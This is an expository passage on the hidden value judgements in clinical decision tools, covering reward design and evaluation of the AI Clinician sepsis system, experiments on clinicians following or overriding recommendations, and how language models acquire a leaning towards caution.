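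The effect is smaller in practice because the records stop after 72 hours, but it can still reverse a recommendation when two treatments score nearly the same. In the invented cases below, the record ends after 5 blocks with a "quick" treatment and after 18 with a "slow" one. The last column uses a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death, as in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025).

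| Survival with each treatment | Best without discounting | Best with +100 and −100, discounted | Best with +100 and 0, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick 80%, slow 84% | Slow | Quick (57.1 to 56.7) | Quick (76.1 to 70.1) |
| Quick 30%, slow 28% | Quick | Slow (−36.7 to −38.0) | Quick (28.5 to 23.4) |

In the first case, discounting favours the treatment that reaches the end of the record sooner, even though the chance of survival is four percentage points lower. In the second, the patient will probably die, and the AI Clinician's reward favours the treatment that postpones the likely penalty, even though the chance of survival is two percentage points lower. A reward of 0 for death removes the incentive to postpone. Without discounting, the two reward functions would always rank treatments identically, so a developer could easily switch from one to the other without realising that, with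 discounting, the choice affects dying patients.

The end of the record is also a poor substitute for the time of death, because a patient who dies on day 60 scores the same as one who dies at the end of the 72nd hour. A physician who knows only that the tool "maximises 90-day survival" would have no reason to suspect any of this.

### Penalties for dangerous doses

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) changed the AI Clinician's reward function. Their team included three of the tool's developers. Clinical experts helped them define four hazards in which a patient receives far too little or far too much of one of the treatments. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, and central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has.

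| Hazard | Situation | Share of such situations in which clinicians did this |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 mm Hg | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 mm Hg | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 37% |

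The original AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer hazardous doses than clinicians had given for each of the four hazards in the table except the third, where the difference could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues then trained a new version that lost 30 points for each hazardous decision. Over 984,269 data points, clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions. The original program recommended 20,079. The new version recommended 18,929, which was 12% fewer than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original program.

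Survival and death are 200 points apart, so, ignoring discounting, the 30-point penalty for one hazardous decision lowers the expected score as much as a 15-percentage-point fall in the chance of survival. The penalties add up, so a patient who survives after seven hazardous decisions scores 100 − 210 = −110, lower than the −100 for a patient who dies without any.

Nobody seems to have intended that comparison. Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was needed to change the program's recommendations. The penalty makes sense as a correction for a program that might misjudge extreme doses, but it would badly mislead anyone who read it as a measure of what matters to patients.

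Decisions classed as hazardous can be reasonable. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately raise the blood pressure of a patient with a certain kind of brain bleed, to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. Clinicians also left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have decided to tolerate it. Some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. The study did not measure whether patients did worse after hazardous decisions, so a 12% reduction in these decisions does not show that the new version would save lives.

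### Rewards that count more than death

According to *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), early sepsis systems based their rewards only on mortality, while many recent ones use SOFA, a score of organ function. A SOFA-based reward gives the program feedback throughout the stay. It also sets how much each organ matters, because SOFA adds up points for different organs, and a point for the kidneys counts as much as a point for the liver regardless of how the patient feels about dialysis.

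Yan and colleagues add separate limits on unsafe physiological states to the reward. This avoids deciding how many points a dangerous blood pressure is worth, although someone still has to set the limits. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. Their reward combines factors that contribute to mortality with indicators from treatment guidelines. A reward inferred from doctors' behaviour may reflect their values as well as their knowledge, much as Watson's rankings did.

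In the most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou and colleagues addressed the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They trained their system on hourly data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Its reward covered short-term outcomes as well as death in hospital, so two treatments with equal survival could score differently if one stabilised patients sooner.

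In data from other hospitals, the system recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, though only 31% had received it, and recommended starting it at lower doses of norepinephrine. Like the AI Clinician, it favoured more use of vasopressors than doctors did. The odds of dying in hospital were about 19% lower among patients whose treatment resembled the recommendation. Deciding when to start one drug is much easier to evaluate than the AI Clinician's choice among 25 combinations every four hours. But the lower odds of death are an association in old records, and a rule that would nearly triple the use of a drug needs stronger evidence.

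### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

A reward with many possible values also lets designers build in risk aversion. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, tested this on a simulation of HIV treatment. Every 20 days for 1,000 days, their program chose the doses of two drugs and received a reward based on the simulated patient's health. The drugs' effectiveness varied at random, so the same strategy could turn out well or badly.

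Their objective, mean-CVaR, combines the average result with the average of the worst tenth:

score = 0.4 × average + 0.6 × average of the worst tenth.

The study compared a program trained this way with a risk-neutral version of the same algorithm, scoring both on a scale where 0 is a random strategy and 100 an expert one. Both learned from a fixed set of simulated records.

| | Average | Worst tenth |
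|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 71.8 | 37.3 |
| Mean-CVaR | 76.0 | 43.7 |

The objective was meant to improve the worst tenth, so that improvement is expected. The higher average is more surprising, because caution normally lowers the average. A perfectly trained risk-neutral program would by definition have at least as good an average as any other, so the risk-neutral version cannot have found the best strategy. Some of the gain therefore probably came from better learning, and it is weak evidence of how much a patient would lose from risk aversion.

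The method did not always help. In a simulated robot task called Hopper, the same kind of objective lowered the average score from 68 to 54 and the score for the worst fifth from 57 to 43. Moghimi and Ku suggest that estimates of the worst outcomes are noisy because they rest on few cases. Such estimates from hospital records would be noisy too, since a rare disaster may appear in them only a few times.

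It also matters whether the program applies its caution to the whole course of treatment or to each decision separately. A program that plans for the worst tenth of outcomes at each of three independent steps is planning for a one-in-a-thousand run of bad luck. Moghimi and Ku found that such programs often became too conservative, so they applied the objective to the final total instead of to each step. But this makes the program's caution depend on how well things have gone so far. Two patients in the same condition today could receive different doses because one had a better month, and a doctor might find that hard to justify to either of them.

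Moghimi and Ku also showed, with investment data, that developers can train several programs with different degrees of caution on the same records. A hospital could in principle let patients or their families choose among such programs. For the AI Clinician, this choice would achieve little without a reward function that distinguished more outcomes.

### Pessimism about rarely used treatments

Programs that learn from records also need to be cautious about rarely used treatments. Suppose 1,000 patients in one state received a low dose and 780 survived, while 10 received a high dose and 9 survived. The high dose looks better, at 90% to 78%, but the difference could easily be luck. With 25 combinations and hundreds of states, some rarely used treatment will nearly always look excellent by chance, and a program that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick it. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment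 Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pull towards treatments that the records cannot verify.

A pessimistic program uses a low estimate of survival instead. If it subtracts two standard errors from the observed rates, the estimates are about 75% for the low dose and 71% for the high dose, so it recommends the low dose. If 1,000 patients had received the high dose with the same 90% survival, the estimate for that dose would be 88% and the program would recommend it.

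Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, has a similar effect without calculating standard errors. A Q-value is the estimated long-term score of an action in a given state. During training, a penalty lowers the Q-values of actions that are rare or absent in the records. Other methods forbid such actions. Sun and Tang, for example, rule out any dose that clinicians would have been very unlikely to choose in that state.

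All of these methods favour common practice, because common treatments have the most data. If doctors rarely use the best treatment, a pessimistic program will rarely recommend it. The program can still choose the better of two common treatments, so Yan and colleagues' complaint that conservative Q-learning can only encourage imitation of clinicians, and cannot improve on them, seems too strong. The advice also depends on local habits. Programs trained at two hospitals could give the same patient different recommendations because doctors at one of them happened to use a drug more often.

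Pessimism about treatments with little data is different from aversion to bad outcomes, and the two can lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose a common treatment cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while a rarely used alternative appears to save almost everyone but leaves them with a mild disability. A risk-averse patient might well want the alternative. A pessimistic program would mark it down for lack of data and recommend the common treatment, which is riskier for the patient. More data on the alternative could change the program's recommendation without changing how averse the patient is to a 20% chance of death.

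Pei and colleagues built a system in which the balance between imitating clinicians and pursuing estimated benefit is unusually easy to adjust. A language model trained on clinicians' decisions proposes several doses, and a separate program picks one mainly by its estimated long-term value. The system imitates clinicians if the model proposes only one dose, and estimated value has more influence as the number of proposals increases. A hospital could at least ask the developers how many proposals they used and why.

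### Judging a program by old records

Researchers usually estimate how well such a program would do from the same kind of records it learned from. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the program would have done. For each block, it divides the probability that the program would choose the recorded dose by the probability that clinicians would. It then multiplies each patient's ratios together to get that patient's weight.

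This works poorly when there are many decisions because few patients match at every one. In the 2018 test data, the vasopressor dose was close to the AI Clinician's recommendation 58% of the time. If matches were independent across blocks, only about one patient in 18,000 would match for all 18. Matches actually cluster, since many patients need no vasopressor. Even so, an estimate can still depend on a small and unusual group.

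Sun and Tang report how small this group can be. They use the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. Their test set contained about 2,750 stays. For programs that made a decision every four hours, the effective sample size on 4-hour data was 162 in their more stable setup. Another program would look like one of the best from its score alone, 96.9 out of 100 compared with the clinicians' 94.1, but its effective sample size was 2.2.

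The AI Clinician's results also look too good. Komorowski and colleagues estimated its score at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for clinicians. Without discounting, those scores would correspond to survival of 92% and 78%. The conversion is rough, because 16% of the patients died in hospital, which would give clinicians a score of 67 rather than 56.9. Even so, the implied benefit is very large for a condition in which, as the researchers point out, attempts to find new treatments had failed for more than a decade.

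In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) analysed a public benchmark that other researchers built from the AI Clinician's original data, with 716 patient states and the same 25 dose combinations. He calculated the exact range of survival rates that a strategy could achieve in this model, from 63.3% to 87.5%. About 81% of the patients in the original data survived for 90 days, so if the model is accurate, perfect dosing would save at most 6 or 7 more patients in every 100.

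Some later estimates are even harder to believe. Festor and colleagues report scores of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the safer version and 0 for clinicians. If these are undiscounted survival scores, they would mean that almost no patients die under the original program's advice and half die under their doctors' care. Festor and colleagues warn that the values depend on the reward function, so the safer version was bound to score somewhat lower. Yan and colleagues claim a 78% reduction in estimated mortality. That would cut 90-day mortality in the 2018 data from 19% to about 4%, well below the 12.5% that Gross found to be the minimum in his model. The studies differ in their patients and methods, but estimates this far apart cannot all be a sound basis for treatment.

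Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest when doctors gave doses close to the recommendation and rose as the gap widened. This is weaker evidence for the recommendations than it seems, because mortality could rise with the gap even if the doses made no difference. A fairly healthy patient may need no vasopressor, and if the AI Clinician recommends none and the doctor gives none, that counts as a perfect match. A large gap is possible only when the doctor gives or the AI Clinician recommends a large dose, which happens mostly in the sickest patients.

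Doctors also act on things the records omit. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that hospitals cannot electronically record some of the fluid a patient loses, for example through the skin. The AI Clinician might then recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient is already swollen with it.

The 4-hour blocks are also a problem because blood pressure can collapse within minutes, and a block that contains both a collapse and a vasopressor does not show which came first. Almost all later sepsis studies copied the 4-hour blocks, although critics objected as early as 2019 that they could miss rapid changes.

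Sun and Tang compared time blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same patients. Programs using 1-hour or 2-hour blocks performed best and most consistently, but only in the setup with a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour. The differences were often small. On 4-hour data, all four programs in that setup scored between 94.4 and 94.9, and the margin of error around each score included the clinicians' 94.1.

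Shorter blocks also discount later survival more heavily unless developers adjust the discount factor. Sun and Tang report a single discount factor, 0.99, for training. If it applied to every block length, survival at the end of an 80-hour record would be worth 45 points with 1-hour blocks and 90 points with 8-hour blocks. In that case, part of the difference between the programs could come from how much they discount later survival.

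### What a physician could see

The AI Clinician's values are less hidden than Watson's. The reward function is in the published research, Imperial College London's *The AI Clinician* offers the code for download, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained the work further in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* after other researchers commented on it. A physician at the bedside would still see only a dosing recommendation, such as "more vasopressor, less fluid", which doesn't show that the reward function ignores disability and subtracts fewer points for later deaths.

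Komorowski and colleagues analysed which variables best predicted the program's recommendations, and concluded that it relied mainly on sensible ones. Like other explanations of this type, a list of variables leaves out the reward, but it can reveal a poor strategy. Gross trained a neural network on the benchmark until it reached the best possible survival of 87.5%, then tested which inputs it depended on. In 93% of patient states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Although the benchmark score didn't show it, the network may have learned to adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition, which could fail badly in a hospital with different treatment habits.

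Habli and colleagues mention a more noticeable problem. The AI Clinician bases its recommendations only on the patient's current state, so it may recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose where a doctor would adjust gradually. They add that doctors who check every recommendation thoroughly gain little from the software, while those who accept recommendations without checking them take responsibility for decisions they do not understand.

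After Pei and colleagues' system chooses a dose, another language model writes a justification from the patient's data. This order prevents a persuasive text from influencing the choice, and the justification lets the doctor check the data. But it does not show why the system ranked this dose above the others, because the model that writes it was not involved in the ranking.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned patients with sepsis to treatment guided by the AI Clinician or a similar system. In 2020, Habli and colleagues wrote that the developers hoped to run trials. In 2022, Festor and colleagues still described the original version as a proof of concept that was not meant to be used without changes. The evaluation by Pei and colleagues in 2026 again relied on old records. Researchers have tested how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's doses, but they don't yet know whether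 patients would live longer if doctors followed them.

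## Experiments on how clinicians use and override recommendations

A tool's hidden values would matter less if clinicians noticed when a recommendation did not suit a patient and overrode it. But clinicians may instead over-rely on the tool, following it even when it is wrong. Researchers have studied both behaviors mostly with written cases on a screen, so much of the evidence concerns what clinicians say they would do.

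### Doses for simulated sepsis patients

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested how the AI Clinician's recommended doses affected prescribing by 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years of experience. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 simulated patients. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with an explanation of how much different variables had contributed to the recommendation.

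The table shows how far the doses were, on average, from those that doctors gave the same patients without help.

| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's doses had a statistically significant effect, and adding the explanation made almost no difference. Other doctors' doses had no significant effect. The measure counts changes in either direction, so ordinary differences between doctors would produce some distance even if they all ignored the extra information. The study doesn't show that doctors trust software more than colleagues, because the AI's doses differed from the other doctors' doses.

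Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case whether or not they saw an explanation. They rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and some commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense. Doctors who found the explanations more useful did not follow the AI's doses more closely, so a hospital will learn little about an explanation's effect on prescriptions by asking doctors how useful they find it. Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed the doses either.

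The program recommended two doses, without a range or a level of confidence. The screen did not show what the reward function counts, or how many more patients the program predicted would survive with its doses than with the doctor's. A doctor who disagreed could not tell whether the program rated the doctor's doses nearly as high as its own or much lower.

Doctors' prescriptions also differed more from one another when the recommended dose was higher than doctors usually gave, and less when it was lower. This may be partly because a dose can't fall below zero, which leaves less room for variation at the low end. The AI Clinician tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give, so it might make fluid doses more uniform and vasopressor doses less so.

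Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, looked more closely at how clinicians reach such decisions. They built an interface for the AI Clinician and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while using it on real patient cases. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI, but didn't seem to change how often they agreed with it. The clinicians fell into four groups:

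- Some ignored the recommendations in every decision.
- Some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole.
- Some accepted at least part of the recommendation every time.
- Some "negotiated", following one part of a recommendation while rejecting, adjusting or delaying another.

Negotiation, in which a clinician follows only part of a recommendation, can produce treatments that nobody has evaluated. If the AI Clinician recommends less fluid and more vasopressor, a doctor who cuts the fluid but delays the extra vasopressor gives the patient less support for blood pressure than either the recommendation or the doctor's original plan would have. The program's estimate of survival doesn't apply to this combination. Sivaraman and colleagues note that the effect of such partial reliance on patients is unknown. Their study also had no correct answer to compare the decisions with, so it can't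 show which of the four groups used the tool best.

### A cancer risk score without a visible cut-off

General practitioners (GPs) in England can refer a patient with possible cancer to a specialist on an urgent pathway with a two-week target. The national guidance is based on a risk threshold of 3%. By the 1975 formula, this threshold implies that the benefit of referring a patient who has cancer is about 32 times the harm of referring one who doesn't.

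Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, gave 157 GPs descriptions of 20 patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs estimated the risk and rated how likely they were to refer, on a five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator that some English practices use, and could revise both answers. They were not told the calculator's name.

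The score led the GPs to change their position on the referral scale in 26% of cases, but to reverse their decision in only 3%. In 47 cases a GP switched from referring to not referring, and in 48 cases the other way. The share of decisions that matched the 3% threshold rose from 63% to 68%, counting "uncertain" as a mismatch.

The GPs' risk estimates changed much more than their decisions. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, analysed the same experiment and found that GPs gave their own estimate and the algorithm's about equal weight. In most earlier studies of advice, people moved less than halfway towards the adviser's estimate, often only a quarter of the way.

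The odds that GPs changed their inclination to refer were also about three times as high when the score was higher than their own estimate as when it was lower. Kostopoulou and colleagues attribute this to caution, and the GPs' comments support this explanation. One GP wrote that a low score "doesn't really influence if I change my answers but a high likelihood does."

But part of the asymmetry could come from the low threshold. Suppose one GP estimates a risk of 10% and sees a score of 1%, while another estimates 1% and sees a score of 10%. If each moves halfway towards the score, both arrive at 5.5%, which is above the threshold. The first GP was going to refer and still should, while the second, who was not going to refer, now has a reason to. A tool can therefore correct a doctor's estimate substantially and still prevent few unneeded referrals.

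Probably few of the GPs had the 3% figure in mind. The researchers didn't mention it, and only four of the 94 GPs who left comments did. Others may have known it, since the comment box didn't ask about a threshold. The guidance that GPs read is a set of procedures with age limits and doesn't state the number. So doctors could see the probability but not the value judgement behind the official advice. A GP who deliberately referred at 2% because she thought a missed cancer was especially bad would have counted as making an inappropriate decision.

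Half of the GPs also read a description of how researchers had developed the algorithm and how accurate it was. They liked the algorithm more at the end of the study, but the description had no detectable effect on their decisions. The description didn't cover how to weigh a missed cancer against an unneeded referral.

### How doctors' values affected referrals

GPs seem to differ consistently in how readily they refer. In two earlier experiments about a year apart, the same 165 GPs judged patients with possible bowel cancer in one and patients with possible cancer of the stomach or gullet in the other. GPs who referred readily in one experiment tended to do so in both, but those who were good at telling which patients needed referral in one were not especially good at it in the other.

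To find out why, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, presented nine patients to 200 GPs who hadn't taken part in the 2022 study. The GPs again answered before and after seeing the score. They left their referral answer unchanged in 75% of cases, moved it away from referral in 15% and towards it in 10%. Afterwards they rated the benefits and harms of referral to patients, the health service and themselves at different levels of cancer risk.

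The value GPs placed on benefits to patients was the strongest predictor of their referrals, followed by benefits and harms to the health service. Benefits and harms to the GP or the practice had no detectable effect. Seeing the score did not significantly weaken the influence of these values.

The GPs also rated how bad it is to miss a cancer and how bad it is to refer someone unnecessarily, each from 0 to 100. The median GP rated missing a cancer 65 points worse. GPs with a larger gap between the two ratings were slightly more likely to refer. An extra 50 points was associated with a rise of about 0.2 on the five-point referral scale, while moving up one category of perceived risk, such as from low to medium, was associated with a rise of 0.8. The GPs gave all of these ratings after making their referral decisions, so some may have adjusted them to fit those decisions.

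When asked more directly about their values, the GPs said they would accept referring a median of 33 patients without cancer to find one cancer. For a group of patients with the same risk, that means 1 cancer in 34 referrals, or a threshold of 2.9%, almost exactly the official one. But the answers ranged widely, and 17% of GPs would accept 90 or more, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1%. GPs who gave higher numbers were not significantly more likely to refer the patients in the study.

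Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that doctors decide by the gist of a situation, using rules such as "better safe than sorry" rather than exact ratios. The answers tended to cluster at round numbers, which fits this explanation. A developer who took 33 as the GPs' value weight would get a plausible cut-off but learn little about how any of them decides.

### One program and 211 nurses

Real decisions can vary a lot even when everyone uses the same software. At NHS 24, a Scottish telephone service, nurses use software to decide whether callers need an ambulance, a doctor or only self-care advice. In *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (2007), O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues matched questionnaires from 211 nurses to the 231,112 calls they took over six months in 2005.

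The nurses recommended self-care for 16% of calls, but the tenth of nurses who recommended it most did so three times as often as the tenth who recommended it least. Chance can explain only a little of this difference, because each nurse took nearly 1,100 calls on average. The service passed calls to whichever nurse was free, so differences between callers probably don't explain much either, apart from differences between day and night shifts.

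The researchers expected nurses who disliked risk to recommend self-care less often, because nobody examines patients who are told to care for themselves. Attitudes to risk varied, with 27% of nurses strongly agreeing that a nurse "must not take any risks with physical illness" and 17% disagreeing. But these attitudes didn't consistently predict decisions. For example, nurses who disagreed that it is better to refer when in doubt recommended self-care slightly less often than those who strongly agreed, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

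This is weak evidence that risk attitude doesn't matter, because the questionnaire measured it poorly. Answers to questions about the same attitude were often inconsistent. A nurse may also face several risks at once, such as missing a serious illness, overloading a busy service and damaging her own reputation. Avoiding one can mean accepting another, so knowing that she is risk-averse isn't enough to predict what she will do.

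Nurses' attitudes to the software were somewhat more clearly related to their recommendations. Nurses who disagreed that it is best to avoid overriding the program had about 1.5 times higher odds of recommending self-care than nurses who strongly agreed, although only four nurses strongly agreed. This suggests that the program tended to send callers to a service and that nurses who trusted their own judgement adjusted for this. The study had no data on what happened to the callers, so it can't show whether the adjustments were right.

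Overrides can also be hard to detect. According to O'Cathain and colleagues, earlier interviews with nurses in the equivalent English service showed that nurses could openly reject the program's recommendation or influence it by how they worked through its questions. A nurse who wants a caller to stay at home might choose the answers that lead to that recommendation. The log would then show that the nurse and the software agreed, even though the nurse's own values had decided the case.

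### When explanations help and when they mislead

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help users catch a tool's mistakes, as developers often hope. The study included 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

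The members of the public judged whether 12 skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles, with and without an AI that was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed by.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
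|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, average accuracy is higher with the explanation than with the prediction alone if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is much worse would need to know which of these mistakes the explanation makes more likely. Most of the improvement from the AI came from recognising harmless moles.

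The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each image. Without AI, their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. The written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

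Xu and colleagues found that wrong AI predictions hardly lowered physicians' accuracy, but this isn't enough to support their conclusion that physicians resisted the AI's errors. Physicians who get only about one case in nine right have few correct answers to lose, and a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis doesn't change the score. Medical students given the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience protects people from the AI's errors.

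Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. This order may also affect how much people defer to the AI. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential people was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. With eight groups of roughly 19 physicians each, the difference is about four people. Final accuracy was the same in both orders.

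Other studies of explanations disagree. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI alone. In a radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, physicians did best when a language model showed its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to such lists. The effect seems to depend on the format and the reader, so the label "explainable" is weak evidence that a tool will help physicians.

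All of these experiments concerned diagnosis, where a biopsy or an expert panel can settle who was right. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) instead studied a treatment choice, showing clinicians antidepressant recommendations from a mock AI system. Nagendran and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study and report that explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. Explanations would probably help even less with a recommendation that is medically sound but rests on the wrong priorities for the patient, which is harder to recognise because checking it against medical knowledge would not reveal the problem.

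### Legal worry

Clinicians may also follow or reject a recommendation in order to protect themselves. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 physicians about an imaginary hospital system that recommends drug doses. The physicians considered their own clinical judgement the best protection for patients and themselves. But they worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital, and they were unsure how to document their use of the AI.

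Mansi and Riedl argue that doctors who expect to be liable for harm after ignoring a recommendation may hesitate to override it, while those who expect to be liable whatever the software recommends may ignore it altogether. They did not measure these effects, and ten interviews can't show which reaction is more common. Doctors' beliefs about the law may matter more than the law itself, since earlier research found that physicians often misjudge their legal risk and that policy changes do little to alter their perception of it.

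In the threshold formula, fear of a lawsuit adds a weight unrelated to the patient's welfare. Suppose a GP considering only the patient's interests would refer at a 3% risk of cancer. If fear of being sued over a missed cancer makes referral seem 50% more valuable to her, her threshold falls to about 2%. A tool that stores its recommendations could strengthen this effect, because a doctor who overrides a correct "refer" leaves a written record of the mistake.

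The GPs' ratings of benefits and harms to themselves did not predict their referrals, but self-protection may still influence referrals in practice. The patients were imaginary, so the GPs faced no risk of being sued, and doctors may be reluctant to admit such motives even to themselves. Some of the telephone nurses in the earlier interviews did treat following the software as the low-risk option.

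### Making a recommendation easier to override

To override a recommendation for good reasons, a clinician needs to see an alternative, the expected outcomes of both options and the point at which the recommendation would change. With the cancer score, the alternative was obvious because a GP either refers or doesn't. With 25 combinations of doses it is less obvious, and the most useful comparison is probably with the dose the doctor was about to give. A display might read "Recommended dose: 81% survival. Your dose: 80%, based on 40 similar patients." The doctor could then see that the expected loss from overriding is small and the evidence is limited.

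Such numbers would have to be much more reliable than the AI Clinician's survival estimates, because a false prediction that the doctor's own dose will lead to more deaths could discourage overrides that patients need.

For the cancer score, the display could also give the flip point. If a patient's risk is 2%, referral is better when the benefit of finding a cancer is more than 49 times the harm of an unneeded referral. The GPs' answers suggest that many doctors would struggle to use that ratio. A sentence such as "Just below the usual referral threshold of 3%" might work better, though it doesn't tell the patient what the threshold assumes.

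The anticoagulant aids, which showed outcomes with and without treatment, improved conversations but hardly changed prescriptions. Asking for the doctor's own judgement first takes little effort, and the dermatology results somewhat support it. None of the experiments with clinicians described above appears to have tested a flip point, and the idea that it would improve overrides is only a proposal.

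A trial could use pairs of written cases that are medically identical but differ in what the patient wants. One patient might accept almost any test to rule out cancer, while another dreads a colonoscopy. If the display works, doctors should override the recommendation more often for the patient whose priorities fall on the other side of the flip point. If they override equally often for both, the display has only changed how much they trust the tool.

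## Language models: default caution and response to patients' wishes

A doctor using a large language model can type in that a patient dreads a particular treatment, which Watson for Oncology and the AI Clinician had no way to accept as input. But the doctor can't tell how much this changes the advice, or what the model would have favored without it.

A language model builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, according to what is likely to follow the text so far. It doesn't look up utilities or compare a probability with a cut-off, but it can still lean towards caution or intervention. If it nearly always recommends waiting when a doctor could reasonably either wait or operate, it affects patients in the same way as a high cut-off for surgery.

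### Where the leaning comes from

Yu and colleagues trace how human values get into a model at each stage of its development and use. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the internet, after choosing the text and removing some of it. If most writing about a symptom advises seeing a doctor, the model will probably tend to advise that too.

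Developers then adjust the model with human feedback. Contractors write sample answers, and raters rank the model's own answers. A second program learns to predict these rankings, and the developers train the model to give answers that the program predicts raters will rank highly. OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

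The reward in this training scores the model's answers, not patient outcomes. A rater who prefers the reply with an extra warning makes the model slightly more cautious without having to decide how many unnecessary scans one early diagnosis justifies.

After training, a hospital or software company can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation and that the doctor usually doesn't see. The doctor's wording also affects the model's answers. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the facts about the short 14-year-old boy who might benefit from growth hormone, and told it to answer once each as the treating physician, the insurance company and the boy's parents. Its advice differed with the role.

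This demonstration used one case, so it doesn't show how large such shifts usually are. But an insurer could put its own role into a system prompt, and a doctor reading the answer might take it for a neutral medical opinion. Leaving out the role doesn't make the answer neutral either, because it then reflects whatever leaning the model's training produced.

### Perceived risk and the decision that follows

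A model that classifies a patient as non-urgent may have either missed the danger or detected and tolerated it. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by asking in every trial for both a danger rating from 0 to 100 and a decision. They fitted a curve relating the decisions to the ratings. If two models rate a patient's danger at 60 but assign different levels of urgency, the method attributes the difference to their attitudes to risk.

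The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Grok 4, along with 100 people, on three tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, dividing money between safer and riskier assets, and triaging a simulated emergency patient whose vital signs changed over 9 to 12 updates. In the triage task, the model or person could decide the patient's urgency at any point, using a standard scale from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (not urgent). Each model completed 100 trials of each task.

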